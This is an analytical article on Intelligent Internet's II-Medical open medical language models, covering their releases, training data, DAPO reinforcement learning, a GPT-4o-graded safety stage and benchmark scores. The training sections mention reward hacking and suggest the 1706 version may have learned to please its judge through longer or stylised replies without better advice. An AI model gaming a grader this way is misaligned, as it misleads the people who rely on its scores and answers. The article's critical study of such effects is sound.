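# II-Medical: Intelligent Internet's open medical AI models

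## What II-Medical is and what it is meant to do

II-Medical is a family of AI models for answering medical questions. Intelligent Internet, a company that Emad Mostaque founded after leaving Stability AI, released four of them between April and July 2025. Anyone can download them for free.

Mostaque managed a hedge fund before he worked in AI. In the podcast interview *The Last Economy* (The Tea with Myriam François, 2025), he said he left finance because doctors told him there was no treatment for his son's autism. He built a team to search the research literature with early language models and worked with doctors to find existing drugs that might help. He believes this helped his son, but concedes that it is a result from one child. He later co-founded Stability AI, which funded the image generator Stable Diffusion, and resigned in March 2024, according to IQ.wiki's *Emad Mostaque*. By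 July 2025 he had a team of about 40, nearly all former Stability colleagues.

### Some terms

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by calculating which token is likely to come next. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, which store everything the model has learned. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers, so that anyone can run the model on their own machine. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps ChatGPT's parameters on its servers, and users send their questions there.

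Intelligent Internet built II-Medical by further training existing models, called base models, from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. This avoided the expense of training a model from scratch. The further training was of two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring program grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

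The II-Medical models also produce a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. For a patient with chest pain, the trace might list possible causes, rule some out using the test results, and then give a diagnosis. This can help on hard questions, but the model has to generate much more text than the answer alone, which matters when it runs on a phone.

### The releases

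All four models came out within ten weeks. Featherless, a company that sells access to open models, gives their dates and sizes in its listings for *II-Medical-7B-Preview*, *II-Medical-8B*, *II-Medical-8B-1706* and *II-Medical-32B-Preview* (all 2025). The download counts come from Hugging Face, the site where Intelligent Internet publishes the models.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Base model | Licence | Downloads in a month |
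|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-7B-Preview | 28 April 2025 | 7.6 billion | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None listed | 20 (June 2026) |
| II-Medical-8B | 12 May 2025 | 8 billion | Qwen3-8B | Apache 2.0 | 4,504 (May 2026) |
| II-Medical-8B-1706 | 16 June 2025 | 8 billion | Qwen3-8B | Apache 2.0 | 471 (May 2026) |
| II-Medical-32B-Preview | 3 July 2025 | 33 billion | Qwen3-32B | Apache 2.0 | 55 (February 2026) |

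Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that lets people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the legal notices. Intelligent Internet's documentation page for the first model, *II-Medical-7B-Preview*, lists no licence, so a business that wanted to build on that model would have no clear permission to do so.

Intelligent Internet replaced the model described in *II-Medical-8B* after five weeks, yet a year later people were still downloading it nearly ten times as often as its successor. *II-Medical-8B-1706* describes the successor, which has an added stage of RL meant to make answers safer and more helpful, and links to compressed copies for weaker machines. Most downloads from the company's own pages are therefore of the version without that stage. However, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than users, and these totals leave out copies that other people host. Still, a few thousand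 downloads a month is a modest reach for a project meant to serve everyone. Mostaque puts the total for Stability's models at 300 million.

The latest model has 32 billion parameters. Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-32B-Preview* describes it as the company's first at that scale, and the company released training data with it. No finished version seems to have followed the preview. As of mid-May 2026, Intelligent Internet's *The Blog* listed one post on medical models, last updated in July 2025, and the newer posts were about software agents, a physics research system and a tool for making videos.

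### The goal

Medicine is one part of a much bigger plan. In *Master Plan (open source, not so secret)*, Mostaque proposes to "gift every human with sovereign AI", meaning AI that its user owns and controls, and he gives II-Medical as an example of the tools he has in mind. *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* describes this as a guarantee that "every person receives a baseline of open, verifiable intelligence". He says explicitly that this should not be a subscription.

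He was more concrete about health in July 2025, on the Moonshots podcast episode *Intelligent Internet Vision and AI Disruption*. He said good healthcare is a right, and he hoped to have a free, open-source app within about a year that would "check every medical decision ever made". He also wanted every cancer patient to have an empathetic AI to help them within a couple of years. In April 2026, the company's home page, *Sovereign AI for a new world*, still described II-Medical as "making expert-level clinical reasoning accessible to everyone". Ten months after the podcast, the company had not announced the app on its blog.

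Although the largest models know more, Mostaque argues that small ones are enough for everyday medicine because it relies on common knowledge. A good general doctor doesn't need to discover anything new, so a model for that job doesn't need the breadth of a frontier system. He told Moonshots that he would not want Dr House, the television diagnostician, as his regular doctor, but would like to be able to call him about a complicated case. Similarly, a small model on the user's device would answer routine questions and pass difficult ones to a larger model elsewhere.

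One of the podcast's hosts added that GPUs, the chips that run large models, are scarce. He estimated that the world has 20 million of them, with another 20 million on the way, so each chip would have to serve 200 of the world's 8 billion people. A model that runs on hardware people already own doesn't need those chips.

Open models also give users more control. Mostaque often points out that OpenAI barred Ukrainians from its image generator DALL-E in 2022. A company can block access to a service, but not to a file that people have already downloaded. Downloading the model can also protect privacy, because if it runs on the patient's phone, a question about a lump or an infection never has to leave the device. In the *Whitepaper*, Mostaque argues that hospitals can trust only software they can rebuild and audit themselves.

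The privacy argument seems right to the extent that people run the model locally. When a small model sends a hard case to a bigger one on a remote server, the patient's details go with it, and the hard cases may well be the sensitive ones.

The audit argument is weaker than it looks, because of Qwen. A hospital can inspect the data that Intelligent Internet has released, but that covers only the further training. Most of what the model knows about medicine, or anything else, came from Alibaba's original training, and Mostaque himself complained on Moonshots that with a Qwen model "you don't know what's inside". His remedy was to train a replacement from scratch on fully open data. Until he does, II-Medical falls short of his own standard. (Even a perfect audit would only tell a hospital what went into the model. Whether the answers are any good is a separate matter, which takes testing.)

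### What "zero inference cost" leaves out

In its blog post on II-Medical, the company advertises "zero inference cost". Inference means running a trained model to get answers. The phrase is fair in one sense, because someone who already owns a decent laptop can download the model and ask it a thousand questions without ever receiving a bill. They still pay for electricity, but a laptop drawing 50 watts for two minutes uses less than two watt-hours, which costs a tiny fraction of a cent.

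An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Compressing it to 4 bits per parameter reduces that to about 4 gigabytes but usually loses some accuracy, and the device needs extra memory to run the model. A recent phone or an ordinary laptop can run the compressed version. The 33-billion-parameter model needs about 66 gigabytes uncompressed and over 16 compressed, which is too much for most phones.

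Mostaque also said on The Tea with Myriam François that the medical model runs on a Raspberry Pi, a bare-bones computer the size of a bank card. He priced the computer at $30 and the solar power to run it at $5. For $60, he said, you could put a top-level doctor anywhere in the world without internet. Some Raspberry Pi boards have enough memory for the compressed model, but those that sell for around $30 usually have a gigabyte or two, which is too little.

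The reasoning traces also make speed a problem. During reinforcement learning, the company allowed answers of up to 12,288 tokens. If a cheap board generates two tokens a second and the model needs 3,000 tokens to reach its answer, the patient waits 25 minutes. That may be tolerable for a question about a rash, but it is too long for someone who needs to know whether to call an ambulance.

People without suitable hardware can pay a hosting company to run the model. Featherless lists II-Medical-8B at $0.468 for input and $1.82 for output, presumably per million tokens, the usual unit. At those rates, a 500-token question with a 3,000-token answer costs a little over half a cent, or about $5.70 for a thousand such questions. But users must send their medical questions to a company's server, so they lose the privacy that is a main reason to run the model locally.

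These costs matter most to the people Mostaque most wants to reach. François told him that fewer than one person in ten uses AI in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and parts of Latin America, mainly because people there lack a smartphone or a connection. He replied that the price of a service like ChatGPT could fall from about $20 a month to around $3 a year, and that people could use it through WhatsApp. That might well work, but a hosted service has running costs and needs a connection, so it is a different proposal from a free doctor that works offline.

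His own funding plan assumes that inference costs money. In the *Whitepaper* he proposes a digital currency, capped at 21 million coins like Bitcoin, which the operators of large computing clusters would earn by doing useful work such as training open models or answering people's queries. Each operator would owe the citizens of its country a daily quota of free use. Within that quota patients would pay nothing, and the buyers of the coins would pay for the machines. The free service therefore depends on enough people wanting the coins, which is uncertain.

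### The promise and the warning

In the same blog post, the company raises the prospect of "doctor-level medical reasoning directly in your pocket". It also states that the model is for research and development only. On the documentation pages for all four models, it adds that the models are not suitable for medical use.

One could try to reconcile these statements in two ways. "Medical reasoning" may just mean working through exam-style questions, which a model might do at a doctor's level without being fit to advise a patient. Or the models may be parts for developers to build with, and the promise may apply to a later, finished product with proper safeguards. Either reading would be reasonable if the company kept to it.

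The company says in its documentation that the model is not ready to treat people, but Mostaque's public claims go further. On Moonshots he said that the technology was "already above a doctor level" and that listeners could use the medical model today. Four months later, on The Tea with Myriam François, he said that it "outperforms a human doctor". The comparison he gave on Moonshots rests on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of written health conversations, which is scored against physicians' criteria and involves no actual patients. People who hear him talk about a $60 doctor for a village without internet will reasonably conclude that the model is ready to treat patients.

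The warning also matters more here than it would for an ordinary online service. When a Moonshots host raised the possibility of a government restricting telemedicine, Mostaque agreed that nobody could force a country to accept AI doctors, but added that people could still take the code and run it locally. That freedom is valuable to a patient with no other help, but it also means that no regulator or doctor checks the model's answers before the person asking sees them, and that the company cannot withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous.

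The company also cannot make sure that anyone updates the model. It notes in the same documentation that medical knowledge needs regular updating, but a model on a device with no internet connection doesn't change after it is installed. Mostaque has talked about freezing the software once it is good enough, with communities revising the data behind it over time. That could keep future versions current, but a clinic that installed II-Medical-8B in 2025 would keep using that version until someone installed a newer one. If the clinic's patients use the model through a third-party app, they may never see the company's warning not to use it for medicine.

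## How the models were trained

Intelligent Internet trained II-Medical-8B in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on worked answers that larger models had written, then with reinforcement learning on hard questions. II-Medical-8B-1706 had an extra reinforcement learning stage, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o graded answers to patients' questions. Almost everything known about this process comes from the company's own blog post and model cards (the models' documentation pages on Hugging Face).

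### Where the examples came from

Intelligent Internet lists four sources of SFT data on the card for II-Medical-8B.

| Source | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public medical reasoning datasets | 103,031 | Questions with worked answers from four existing collections, one of them in Chinese |
| Medical questions answered by QwQ | 225,700 | 183,000 questions from MedMCQA, 32,700 from MedReason and 10,000 from MedQA |
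| Reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 338,055 | Medical and biology questions picked out of general collections |
| Mathematics | 15,000 | Reasoning traces meant to improve reasoning in general |

QwQ is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training a small model on a bigger model's output, called distillation, is cheap because nobody has to pay doctors to write out their reasoning. The small model can learn useful habits this way, such as checking a diagnosis against each test result, but it learns mistakes just as easily. If R1's traces describe a drug as safe in pregnancy when it isn't, SFT trains II-Medical to repeat the error.

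The R1 traces came from public collections that cover many subjects, three of which hold about 2.8 million examples in total, judging by their names. To find the medical examples, the company used a small model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. It then used the k-means algorithm to group the questions into 50,000 clusters. Another Alibaba model labelled the subjects of the ten questions nearest the centre of each cluster, and the company applied the majority label to the whole cluster. It kept the clusters labelled medicine or biology.

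This method needs at most 500,000 labels instead of millions, but it makes some sorting errors. For example, a question about drug doses that is grouped with algebra problems will be discarded with them. The method also selects only for subject, so a trace that ends in the wrong diagnosis is as likely to be kept as a correct one. The answers in some of the public collections may have been checked beforehand, but the company doesn't describe any such check of its own for this model.

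Intelligent Internet removed unfinished traces, questions of three words or fewer, and traces that contained the word "Wait" more than 47 times. Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they change their approach, so a trace with that many is probably repeating itself without making progress. The "Wait" filter removed about 3% of the traces.

### Keeping test questions out

MedQA and MedMCQA also supply questions for the company's own tests. If a test question is in the training data, a model can score well by reproducing a memorised answer. To prevent this, the company decontaminated the data. It removed training examples that shared a run of ten words with any test question, then used fuzzy matching, which measures the overall similarity of two texts, with a 90% threshold.

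If a test question describes a 54-year-old man with chest pain and a training question differs only in giving his age as 55, both steps should catch the training question, but they would miss a thorough paraphrase. The ten-word rule can also remove training questions that don't copy a test question, because the common exam phrase "which of the following is the most likely cause of" is ten words long.

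Neither step can help with any test questions that Qwen3-8B had already seen in Alibaba's original training.

### Totals that don't match

The four sources add up to 681,786 examples, but the company gives a total of 555,000 on the model card and 581,204 in the blog post. It may have counted each source before filtering and decontamination, which could explain the lower totals.

The lower total may have been copied from the previous model by mistake, though this is a guess. Intelligent Internet gives the same 555,000, and the same count for every source, on the model card for II-Medical-7B-Preview. That card lists one more filter, which removed traces of 7,143 words or more. Without that filter, more examples would remain, which would fit the higher total in the blog post.

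The company also gives two different batch sizes, 128 on the card and 32 in the post. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes between adjustments to its parameters. Over eight passes through the 555,000 examples, a batch of 128 means about 35,000 adjustments, and a batch of 32 means about 139,000. The figures could both be right if four groups of chips each handled 32 examples at once, but if not, anyone trying to reproduce the model has to guess which one to use.

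For II-Medical-8B-1706, Intelligent Internet used far more data (2,197,741 examples) and checked it more carefully. It had Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger Alibaba model, answer each exam question six to ten times and kept only the correct answers, which yielded 873,497 examples. Another 1,025,903 came from textbooks, clinical guidelines, patients' questions and general instructions. For the medical material in this group, GPT-4o compared each answer with a known good one, and the company kept only answers that scored at least 8 out of 10.

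Discarding wrong answers is a clear improvement on the earlier recipe, but it can't guarantee good reasoning. On a question with four options, a model that guesses blindly ten times has a 94% chance of being right at least once, and the trace behind that correct guess then goes into the training data as a correct example.

The company also tightened decontamination to runs of eight words and a similarity of 80%. However, an earlier version of the same card listed a total of 2.3 million examples and the old thresholds of ten words and 90%. The stricter rules might account for the smaller total, but both versions describe the same model, so it is unclear which data the company trained it on.

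Intelligent Internet linked to a public copy of the training data for II-Medical-7B-Preview. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it announced the release of both the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning datasets. Researchers can search this data for test questions or bad medical advice, which they can't do with most commercial models, but they can't determine the batch size from it.

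### Reinforcement learning with DAPO

For RL the company used DAPO, an algorithm that researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong described in *DAPO* (2025). The model writes 16 answers to the same question. In the original version, a program compares each one with the known solution and gives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. DAPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

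$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is (4 − 12) / 16 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.5 / 0.87, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the four right answers more likely and the tokens in the other twelve less likely. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect.

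If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. DAPO drops such questions and draws new ones until the batch is full. To fill batches of 512, Intelligent Internet generated answers to 1,536 questions at a time, so it could drop up to two-thirds of them before generating more.

The next step is to limit how far a single batch can change the model. For each token, DAPO computes the ratio $r$ of its new probability to its old one, and adjusts the parameters to increase the average of

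$$\min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 0.8,\ 1.28)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.28 with 1.28. Further change in the same direction doesn't improve the objective once a token has become 28% more likely in an answer with a positive advantage, or 20% less likely in an answer with a negative advantage.

Older methods usually set both limits at 20%. A token with a probability of 1% could then rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% could rise to 100%. The DAPO team found that with these limits, the model's answers soon became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 28% lets the probability of unusual reasoning steps rise more in each round. In a medical trace, such a step might be mentioning a rare disease that turns out to be the right diagnosis.

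DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group instead of averaging each answer first, so long answers count for more. It also penalises answers that are too long. With Intelligent Internet's settings, the penalty starts at 8,192 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 12,288, the maximum length. A correct answer of 10,240 tokens would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

Most of these settings come from the DAPO team, which chose them for mathematics. The team's 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest, compared with 30% using the simpler algorithm they started from. Dropping the uninformative questions added 8 of those 20 points, but the team introduced the changes one after another, so the measured contribution of each depends partly on the order. These results are good evidence that the method works on problems whose answers a program can check.

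Multiple-choice medical questions are like that too, but they are easier to guess correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess almost never earns a reward. A random guess on a four-option question earns one a quarter of the time, and DAPO then reinforces the whole trace, including any bad reasoning in it. Over many questions, sound reasoning should still be reinforced more often because it is right more often, but the signal is noisier than in mathematics.

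### The safety stage

After the release of II-Medical-8B, users found its answers too short and too much like exam answers. This is not surprising given its training. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one correct answer, whereas a worried parent may forget to mention the child's age and needs to know what to watch for overnight and when to go to hospital.

The company responded with another round of RL, this time on questions that patients had asked. A program can't mark answers to such questions by matching them to a correct option, so the company had GPT-4o compare each of II-Medical's answers with a reference answer and grade it from A to E. The 8B model's answers grew from about 1,800 tokens to about 2,300.

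Longer answers may well be better here, since the complaint was that answers were too short. But length is weak evidence of quality, because a vital warning and padding both make an answer longer. The penalty for long answers doesn't discourage padding in shorter ones, because it starts at 8,192 tokens. If GPT-4o is biased toward wordy answers, II-Medical will become wordier.

Not every II-Medical model went through this stage, as the model cards make clear.

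| Model | Passes through the SFT data | RL stages on the model card |
|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-7B-Preview | 4 | Reasoning |
| II-Medical-8B | 8 | Reasoning |
| II-Medical-8B-1706 | 6 | Reasoning, then safety and helpfulness |
| II-Medical-32B-Preview | 4 | None |

The blog post's figures on longer answers are also for the 8B model. If the 32B model's card is complete, Intelligent Internet trained its largest medical model without RL or a stage aimed at safety. Alibaba's training of Qwen3-32B may partly make up for this, but it wasn't designed for patients.

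### What the judge rewards

Intelligent Internet made the reference answers by rewriting doctors' replies to real patients. The replies came from *ChatDoctor*, for which Li, Li and colleagues (2023) collected about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors from the website HealthCareMagic. The researchers wanted real questions because invented ones tend to be too specific and too similar. They removed very short conversations automatically and erroneous answers by hand, deleted names, and corrected the grammar with software.

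The company nevertheless tells GPT-4o that the reference comes from a real doctor. That is only partly true, since a rewrite can add claims the doctor never made or remove an important caveat. The label also gives GPT-4o a reason to defer to the reference when it conflicts with the model's own medical knowledge, even when that knowledge is better.

There is a reasonable case for using references. Without them, GPT-4o would grade only on its own judgement, and II-Medical could learn to write whatever GPT-4o tends to rate highly. A reference ties the grade to something a doctor once told a patient. If the original reply was curt, rewriting it may have made it a better example of the kind of answer users were asking for.

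Doctors also make mistakes, particularly when they answer strangers online without examining them. Li and colleagues reproduce one exchange from a second website, iCliniq, in which a patient with a one-sided headache fears a brain tumour. The doctor suggests a brain scan but says a tumour headache would be on both sides and come with vomiting. The claim about tumour headaches is too definite, because tumours can cause one-sided headaches and many patients don't vomit. If a reference answer contained that claim, II-Medical could lose marks for a more careful answer that disagreed with it.

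DAPO would then amplify the error. Suppose 4 of 16 answers repeat a mistake in the reference and get a high grade, while the other 12 are correct and get a low one. Each of the four wrong answers receives an advantage of +1.73, as the right ones did in the earlier example. This holds whatever numbers the company assigns to the grades, because the formula depends only on how each answer compares with the group.

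The same dataset also went into SFT. The company lists 215,647 ChatDoctor examples in the data for II-Medical-8B-1706, all of which GPT-4o had scored highly against a known answer. A mistake in the dataset could therefore affect the model twice, first as an example to imitate and then as a standard for grading its answers. The best remedy would be for independent doctors to review a random sample of the reference answers. A few hundred would be enough to estimate roughly how many contain serious errors.

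The DAPO team avoided learned graders because these usually lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. They also removed a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They argued that reasoning training doesn't need it, and contrasted this with training on human preferences, which aims to improve a model's behaviour without changing it too much. The safety stage looks much more like preference training, yet Intelligent Internet lists the same settings for both of its RL stages, with no drift penalty among them.

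The company's blog post gives an example question about a father taking oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller. A good answer to such a question has to get many details right, as the drug's official label shows. *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Oxaydo, a brand of oxycodone tablet, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in April 2024, warns that extended opioid use may reduce fertility in men and women, and that nobody knows whether the effect is reversible. Long-term users may also have low levels of male sex hormones, but studies have not established whether opioids are the cause.

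Nobody has studied whether a father's use of oxycodone raises the risk of birth defects, according to *Oxycodone* (2026), a fact sheet from MotherToBaby, a non-profit service that advises on drugs in pregnancy. The fact sheet also states that, in general, what a man takes is less likely to affect a pregnancy. If the reference answer were simply not to worry, it would be roughly right about the baby but wrong about the couple's chances of conceiving. GPT-4o would then be grading II-Medical against an answer that left out a warning on the drug's label.

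A safe answer also has to allow for the father becoming frightened and stopping the drug at once. The FDA label warns that sudden withdrawal in physically dependent patients has led to uncontrolled pain and suicide, so the answer should tell him to talk to his doctor before changing the dose. If the reference answer omits this, II-Medical will be rewarded for including it only if GPT-4o gives credit for advice the supposed doctor left out.

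## What the company's own tests show

In its later tables, Intelligent Internet reports its models' results on ten tests. Nine consist of exam questions with one right answer. In the tenth, HealthBench, the model replies to a message about someone's health and a second model grades the reply. The company's further training raised exam scores for every version, but only II-Medical-8B-1706 clearly beat its base model on HealthBench.

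### Exam questions

MedQA's questions follow the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA's come from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. MedBullets is a study site for US medical students, and MedXpertQA has specialist-level questions. The company also used small question sets from *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and the medical questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test.

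Intelligent Internet published the HealthBench scores and ten-test averages below with its 32B model. The exam averages are calculated from its figures for the other nine tests.

| Model | Nine exam tests | HealthBench | Ten-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (base) | 65.18 | 42.27 | 62.89 |
| II-Medical-8B | 70.86 | 40.02 | 67.77 |
| II-Medical-8B-1706 | 73.14 | 46.80 | 70.47 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 71.21 | 47.08 | 68.80 |
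| II-Medical-32B-Preview | 74.24 | 47.24 | 71.54 |

In the company's best result, II-Medical-8B-1706 scores about two points higher on exams than the unmodified Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. This supports Mostaque's view that a small model can contain enough knowledge for everyday medicine, at least as far as exams can measure that knowledge.

The gains vary a lot between tests. This table gives the change in points from each model's base.

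| Test | 8B | 8B-1706 | 32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets, 4 options | +9.4 | +12.0 | +8.9 |
| MedBullets, 5 options | +9.4 | +12.0 | +3.3 |
| MedQA | +6.5 | +7.2 | +1.1 |
| MedXpertQA | +5.7 | +10.0 | +3.4 |
| MedMCQA | +5.0 | +7.9 | +1.0 |
| PubMedQA | +4.8 | +5.9 | +3.0 |
| Lancet | +4.1 | +5.3 | +3.2 |
| NEJM | +3.5 | +8.0 | +3.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | +2.6 | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| HealthBench | −2.3 | +4.5 | +0.2 |

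MedBullets has only 308 questions, so a gain of 9.4 points means 29 more correct answers, which is unlikely to be luck. But the two MedBullets rows use the same questions with different numbers of answer options, so the average counts much of this gain twice.

The 32B model's 8.9-point gain looks less reliable. Adding a fifth answer option lowers the score of every other model in the company's table by 2 to 6.5 points, but it lowers Qwen3-32B's by less than one. Qwen3-32B's four-option score is therefore probably a bit low by chance, which would exaggerate the gain over it.

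Intelligent Internet also published the first 8B model's scores from before reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger models' worked answers brought its average on the nine exams to 69.3, and reinforcement learning added another 1.5 points. The fine-tuning therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement over Qwen3-8B.

Two of the tests, MedMCQA and MedQA, share a source with the training data, so the model had practised on the same kind of question even if decontamination removed every copied one. Memorised test questions can't be the main explanation for the gains, though, because the biggest ones are on MedBullets, which is not among the listed training sources. (MedBullets does prepare students for the same licensing exam that MedQA imitates, so practice on one should help with the other.)

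One way to check is to rescore the models without any test questions that still match the training data. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedPsy* for a rival family of small medical models. Removing 157 questions, about 1% of the total, didn't change the ranking of the models.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI built HealthBench from 5,000 conversations about health, some with patients and some with professionals. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model has to write the next reply. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the seven themes the conversations cover, which include recognising emergencies, asking for missing details, and expressing uncertainty when the evidence is weak.

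A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 grading criteria, each for a particular conversation. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A model judges whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the most points a reply could earn.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, part of a library of AI tests that the UK's AI Security Institute helped create, gives an example of the scoring. A woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to ask her doctor about dosing. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical.

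A reply that meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one scores 22 out of 22, or 100%. If it ignores the needles, it scores 16/22, or 73%. If it also makes something up, it drops to 8/22, or 36%.

According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. This helps explain why physicians writing replies without AI scored only 13% in OpenAI's original study. A doctor is likely to write less than a language model, and so to mention fewer of the points covered by the criteria.

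This low score makes Mostaque's claim that the technology is "already above a doctor level" less impressive. The claim is true on HealthBench, but it is also true of Qwen3-8B, which scored 42.27 before Intelligent Internet trained it. HealthBench grades written replies against a checklist, which leaves out most of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient or following up the next week.

### The comparison with o1 and GPT-4.5

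On the model card for II-Medical-8B, the company reports a HealthBench score of 40% and calls this comparable to two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4.5. The comparison with o1 is fair, since OpenAI lists o1 at 41.8% in a chart for its open-weight models. That chart doesn't include GPT-4.5.

Intelligent Internet's first results table left out Qwen3-8B, the Alibaba model that II-Medical-8B was built on, but included Qwen2.5-7B, an older and weaker Alibaba model. The company later published a table with Qwen3-8B, which scored 42.27 against II-Medical-8B's 40.02. The base model was already as good as o1 on this test, and the first round of medical training made it slightly worse.

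A drop of 2.25 points is small but probably real. In Inspect Evals' runs of HealthBench on 250 conversations, the standard errors were about 2 points. With all 5,000 conversations, they should be about 0.4 points for each model's score and 0.6 for the difference between two models. By the same estimate, the 32B model's gain over its base model is indistinguishable from zero, whether one uses the score of 47.24 on its model card or the 47.50 in the company's blog post.

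Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, ran an experiment that helps explain how medical training could raise a model's exam scores without making it better at answering people. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the version that Alibaba had not yet trained to hold conversations, and varied what they rewarded it for.

| Rewards during training | MedBullets | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw model) | 30.7 | 22.1 |
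| Right answers to exam questions | 64.5 | 24.2 |
| Replies that meet written criteria | 44.8 | 63.7 |
| Both | 64.0 | 65.4 |

Exam practice more than doubled the MedBullets score and added 2 points on HealthBench. The first II-Medical-8B had mostly exam practice, which would explain why it didn't improve at conversation. The slight fall may have come from supervised fine-tuning, where imitating hundreds of thousands of exam-style answers weakened the conversational habits Alibaba had already trained into the model.

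Training on medical questions doesn't always lower a model's HealthBench score. Vitabile and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such questions, and its score rose from 63 to 74 during SFT. Their example answers came from Baichuan-M3, a medical model that itself scored well on HealthBench. The score stayed at 74 after they used RL on exam questions. This suggests that the quality and style of the example answers matter more than whether the questions come from exams. The company could test this by running HealthBench on the version of II-Medical-8B from before RL.

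### Why the 1706 version scored higher

II-Medical-8B-1706 scored 46.80, which is 6.8 points above its predecessor and 4.5 above Qwen3-8B. The company calls this comparable to Google's MedGemma-27B, a medical model more than three times the size, which scored 46.54 in the same table.

This version had better-filtered data, many more examples of general medical advice, and the added safety stage. The safety stage may well have mattered most, because the 32B model was apparently trained without it and barely improved on HealthBench. But the two models also started from different base models, and the 32B model's base, Qwen3-32B, already had a higher score.

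Part of the gain may also come from longer replies, which have more chances to meet criteria. OpenAI now corrects for length on HealthBench by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter replies, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The correction can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1 drops from 64.2 to 50.9 because its replies average 4,222 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with replies of 1,764 characters, rises from 55.6 to 57.0.

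The safety stage made II-Medical's answers about 500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters, longer. If all the extra text were in the reply the judge grades, OpenAI's length correction would subtract 12 points, much more than the 6.8-point gain. But the company's token counts may include the reasoning trace, which the correction ignores. The correction would erase the gain if the final replies had grown by about 1,130 characters, a little over half of the extra text.

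Something similar happened to other medical models. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 49.3 on HealthBench, against 39.4 for its base model. Its lead shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6 when they corrected for length at 1.47 points per 500 characters, the rate OpenAI applies to a separate test for clinicians. A rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters would eliminate the lead.

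Scores can improve without longer replies. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training against written health criteria cut the average final answer from 683 tokens to 364. Longer replies can still be useful, since users had found the first II-Medical-8B too brief.

The judge may also have distorted the scores. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI's standard judge for HealthBench is GPT-4.1. Intelligent Internet had trained the 1706 version to get good grades from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. If both models give higher grades to answers with a certain layout or tone, the 1706 version could have learned to supply it without giving better advice.

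Vitabile and colleagues tried three judges from different developers on the same five models. Their 4B model scored 74.0, 66.3 or 51.3 depending on the judge, but the order of the five models never changed. This is reassuring about rankings in general, but less so about II-Medical, because Vitabile and colleagues' own models were rewarded during RL for matching exam answers and had no opportunity to learn a judge's preferences.

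Checking whether reply length or the choice of judge explains the 1706 version's gain would be fairly easy. Someone could collect replies from both 8B versions to the 5,000 conversations, have a judge from another developer grade them, and apply OpenAI's length correction. If the 1706 version still led by several points, neither could explain much of the gain. Doctors could then compare pairs of replies of similar length without knowing which model wrote which. To isolate the effect of the safety stage, the company would have to run the same test on a copy of the model from just before that stage.

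### Beating larger models

In its blog post, the company claims its model outperforms systems "over 10 times larger". The largest model of known size in its tables is HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model from 2024. At 72 billion parameters, it is nine times the size of II-Medical-8B, so the claim is slightly exaggerated.

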